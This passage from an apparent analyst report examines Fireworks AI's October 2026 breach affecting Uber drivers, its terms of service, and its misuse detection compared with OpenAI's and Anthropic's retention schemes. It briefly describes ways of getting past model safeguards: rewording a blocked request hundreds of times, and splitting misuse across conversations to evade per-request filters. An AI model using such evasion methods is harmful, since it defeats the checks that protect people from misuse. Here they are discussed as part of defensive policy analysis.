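Uber lost the most sensitive data of the three: drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. Early reports gave a partial count of 7,870 people, the sum of the figures for Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. Uber then told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people in total, according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. As of November 17, it was unclear whether the number would grow.

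David compares the dates in Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general with Fireworks's own. The attacker used the stolen credentials to access Uber's data on October 7, the day after Fireworks found the misuse and started to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connection. The attacker may have held credentials that Fireworks had not yet identified, but a warning on October 6 might still have let Uber close the connection in time. A buyer could reasonably ask for a contract that requires notice within 24 hours of a suspected compromise, even if the supplier does not yet know whose data is affected.

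Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but said that "no alerts were triggered" because the attacker was using Fireworks's credentials. The theft therefore looked like legitimate access by Uber's supplier. An alert for unusual volume might have caught it, if Fireworks did not normally read so many records.

Zero retention would not have covered these records in the form Uber shared them. David describes the source as a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, so the attacker was reading stored files, not prompts. Uber has not explained why an AI supplier needed driver's licence numbers. IT之家's *第三方供应商Fireworks AI遭黑客入侵，近15万Uber司机驾照信息泄露* (2026) reports that when TechCrunch asked for more detail, Uber referred it to Fireworks, whose spokesperson did not answer specific questions about the incident. If the task did not require the full numbers, Uber could have prevented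 the worst of the loss by masking them, without any change at Fireworks.

### What Fireworks has not disclosed

By mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials. Without that explanation, customers cannot tell whether replacing the credentials fixed the underlying weakness. Fireworks had also not said how many of its more than 10,000 customers were affected, beyond "a limited number" of accounts.

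It is also uncertain whether one group carried out both intrusions. Fireworks attributed the second to "the unauthorized third party", which suggests the same attacker, but Bloomberg reported that the company gave no information about who was responsible for it. David points out that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion led to the losses at Notion, Cursor and Uber.

The breaches do not prove that Fireworks's auditors made a mistake, because an auditor tests samples of particular controls over a past period, and an attacker needs only one weakness that the tests missed or did not cover. Fireworks's research machines may well have been outside the audit's scope, since companies often describe only production systems to the auditor. A buyer should ask whether the SOC 2 report covers those machines and the cloud company that hosted them, and whether its period includes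 October 2026. If the period ended earlier, the buyer should ask when the next report is due and get a written summary of Unit 42's findings in the meantime.

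## What customers may not do, and how the rules are enforced

Fireworks AI's terms of service list what customers may not do. The company does not appear to have a separate acceptable use policy, as many AI companies do. ConductAtlas tracks only its terms and privacy policy. The latest terms on record are dated July 10, 2026. ConductAtlas has found the clauses on competition and AI training in that version, but most of its other quotations come from the spring, so buyers should check those against the current text.

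Customers accept the terms by using the service, according to the clause in ConductAtlas' *User Content License Grant*. The standard terms strongly favour Fireworks, so a large customer has good reason to try to negotiate its own contract.

### Forbidden uses

The main clause, which ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy* reproduces, bans any use that breaks the law or a contract, or violates someone's rights, including privacy and intellectual property rights. It also bans use that is fraudulent, false, deceptive or defamatory, or that promotes hatred, violence or harm. The same clause bans anything that may be "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)" to Fireworks, its suppliers, its users or anyone else.

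The clause doesn't name technical fields such as malware or biology, so customers whose work is close to what it prohibits have little guidance on what is allowed. For example, a security firm might use GLM-5.2 to write an exploit for a client's software, with the client's permission. The work is legal, but Fireworks could still decide that it is harmful, so the firm should get written approval before it starts.

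Fireworks bars minors unless a parent or guardian supervises them and agrees to the terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Minor User Restriction*. It is unclear whether a pupil who uses a homework app built on Fireworks counts as using "the Service". The app's developer should ask Fireworks, since few parents will have read its terms.

Other rules protect Fireworks's business. Customers may not use the service to build competing products or "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service", according to the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions*. Read literally, the benchmarking rule forbids buyers from comparing Fireworks's speed with a rival's before signing. It might also forbid the hijacking tests that anyone deploying an agent ought to run. Fireworks is unlikely to pursue a prospective customer for testing its product, but a company that plans to publish its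 results should ask Fireworks first.

### Training other models

Customers may not use "any content available on or via the Service" to train or develop AI, or for technology meant to identify people, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on AI/ML Training Use of Service Content*. This could rule out distillation, in which a company trains a small model on a larger one's answers. For example, a retailer might have DeepSeek R1 write 100,000 replies to customer complaints and train a small model on them. DeepSeek allows this, but Fireworks' terms may prohibit it, since a model's answers are arguably content available through its service.

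Read literally, however, the clause would also ban fine-tuning, which Fireworks sells, because a dataset that a customer uploads for it is content on the service. The clause also mentions captions and keywords, which suggests that its drafters had website material in mind. Fireworks probably does not mean to ban all training on outputs, but ConductAtlas reads the clause broadly in an AI-generated analysis, and a court or arbitrator might too. A company planning to distil a model should get permission in its contract.

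### Staff, content and disputes

A company is "solely responsible and liable" for everything its users do on its account, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Organizational Account Liability*. If a contractor breaks the terms, Fireworks can treat the company as having broken them, even if nobody at the company knew. Someone who steals an API key might not count as one of the company's users, so a buyer should ask who pays for stolen usage.

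Fireworks' rights over customers' content are harder to establish. The AI-generated summary in ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service* describes a broad intellectual property clause with a licence to Fireworks. But ConductAtlas has withdrawn some of the clauses it had published from the document, and neither of its two records with titles about a content licence includes the text of one. A buyer should check the terms themselves for what Fireworks may use the content for, how long the licence lasts and whether Fireworks can pass it on.

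One of those records, ConductAtlas' *Fireworks IP License Over User Content*, instead quotes a clause under which customers do not possess "any rights to data stored by or on behalf of Fireworks" on its servers. Fireworks AI's *Data security* says the opposite, that customers "maintain ownership of their data". The clause overrides anything in the terms that contradicts it, so a customer relying on the documentation would be in a weak position. Privacy law may give individuals rights that the clause cannot remove, but it would not help a company whose fine-tuning dataset contained no personal data. Such a company needs a signed agreement that it owns what it uploads.

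Fireworks can also suspend or close an account without notice, reason or liability, according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Termination Without Cause*. ConductAtlas adds that Fireworks does not commit to returning data afterwards. Such clauses are common in online services, but they matter more when a company's product can't run without the supplier. Customers can protect themselves by keeping their own copies of datasets and fine-tuned weights and having a second host ready.

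Under the standard terms, customers must usually take complaints to a private arbitrator rather than a court. ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service* (2026) also lists a waiver of jury trials and class actions. Customers can opt out of arbitration in writing within 30 days of first accepting the terms. ConductAtlas logged these provisions as new in July, but they may be older. Its version history shows 174 sentences removed from the terms on July 2 and 213 added on July 8, so its comparison probably began with an incomplete copy. The waiver would keep most customers out of a class action over the October breaches. Uber's drivers never accepted Fireworks's terms, so the waiver presumably does not bind them.

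### Three layers of rules

A person using a chatbot built on Fireworks may have to follow Fireworks's terms, the underlying model's licence, and the rules of the company that built the chatbot.

Model licences differ widely in what they require of developers. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 binds anyone who "access[es] or use[s]" the model, including through a host. It forbids uses such as weapons development and requires developers to tell their users about known dangers of their systems. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. That licence doesn't list forbidden uses or require developers to disclose known dangers.

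A model's name can be misleading about which licence applies. Fireworks AI also offers six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek built two of them on Llama, so Meta's licence still applies to those two.

Fireworks bans customers from breaking contracts and violating intellectual property rights, so a customer who breaches Meta's licence probably breaches Fireworks's terms as well. Meta would struggle to notice, since it cannot see what people do with Llama on someone else's servers. Amazon makes the model makers' terms easier to find. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that other companies' models may carry additional terms, and lists them by seller.

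The rules can also depend on how a customer buys the service, since Fireworks AI says it works under Microsoft's terms in Foundry. Microsoft says it assesses the open models it sells directly for safety and risk, and it presents Fireworks as the option for customers who want the newest models or more speed. A model's presence in Foundry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft has assessed it.

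The company that builds the chatbot has to write its own rules for its users. If one of its 50,000 users generates threats, Fireworks sees requests from a single account and could suspend the whole company. The company's rules should therefore forbid at least what Fireworks forbids, and the company needs a way to identify and block the person responsible.

### What Fireworks can see

Fireworks says it added no moderation to DeepSeek V3 and R1. It may treat newer models differently, but it describes no filters in its retention policy. If it uses none, the model's own refusals are the only check on incoming requests, and CAISI's exploit tests of GLM-5.2 showed that such refusals can be weak.

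Fireworks can still filter prompts under zero retention. A program could read each prompt in memory, block the dangerous ones and keep only a label such as "malware". OpenAI already screens individual requests from its zero-retention customers. However, Fireworks cannot review earlier prompts when something seems wrong, because it has not kept them.

Fireworks can use the records that remain to detect stolen keys more easily than abuse by customers. If an account that normally uses 2 million tokens a day suddenly uses 400 million overnight, someone has probably stolen its key. But a phishing email can have the same number of tokens as a birthday invitation. If a victim or the police reported the phishing, Fireworks could match the time of the message to an account, but it would have no prompt to check. Fireworks does have prompts from batch jobs and stored conversations, but it does not explain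 in its retention policy whether it searches them for misuse, which may matter to customers with confidential data.

Fireworks discloses little about enforcement. Its page *Why might my account be suspended even with remaining credits* lists spending limits, failed payment checks, manual reviews and special contract terms, but not misuse. That omission is weak evidence, since the page answers a billing question and a manual review could cover misuse. Still, Fireworks does not appear to have published how it investigates misuse, how many accounts it has closed for it or how a customer can appeal.

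Model developers have also said little about enforcement. In 2023, Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers and found that all ten published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A longer 2024 paper with the same title also considers the possible harms of strict enforcement. The figures are old and concern developers rather than hosts, but Fireworks's silence would not have been unusual among those developers.

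### How OpenAI and Anthropic look for patterns

Some misuse is hard to detect from a single request. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A filter that reads each conversation separately might allow both.

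In August 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to connect them, called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the conversations stay on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff never see the text, even after an alert. The customer can investigate using its own records and share some of them if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider release in September.

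The proposal would loosen zero retention, since somebody has to keep the conversations for the software to compare. OpenAI also makes an exception to its usual promise by keeping images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. It does this because US law requires providers to report such material when they find it. Fireworks AI lists no such exception in its retention policy. The omission is not a breach, because the law does not require companies to search for the material, but a buyer could ask how Fireworks would handle a report.

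Anthropic began with a stricter approach. From June 9, 2026, it kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero-retention agreements or bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years and that approved staff could read it through a logged process. One reason for the policy was an attack in which someone rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until a version gets through.

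Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 on those terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that customers accustomed to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if competitors kept less strict terms.

Within three months Anthropic changed its retention requirement. Under its new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers must still keep 30 days of data, but they can keep it in their own cloud storage. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from the autumn and, in the meantime, to let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications.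 Other customers remain under the standard policy.

### Privacy against misuse detection

The case for Fireworks's approach is that nobody can steal, subpoena or read a prompt that no longer exists. As far as Fireworks knows, the October attackers got no prompts from ordinary requests. Courts can also stop a company from deleting data, as in 2025, when a judge in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had nothing of theirs to preserve. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want the same protection.

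The safety case for screening requests is that Fireworks runs capable models with uneven safeguards and stores no record of most of what people ask them. Screening would at least make misuse harder for criminals who don't have their own hardware. The largest models need expensive chips, and the market for stolen access suggests that many criminals would rather use someone else's. Well-funded attackers whom Fireworks blocked could still run the models elsewhere, because the weights are public.

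Fireworks could screen content in memory for the most serious dangers without weakening its retention promise, and it could publish what it blocks. The filter would block some legitimate security research, and some customers chose Fireworks because it doesn't add a filter. The filter would also miss an attacker who spread the work over several conversations.

Catching that attacker requires a record of the conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic both propose to let the customer store it. This protects the text from the AI company's staff, but software the company supplies still has to read it, and neither company explained in detail how that would work when it announced its plans. The record is also a new target for thieves. In October, an attacker copied agent sessions from Cursor's own cloud storage.
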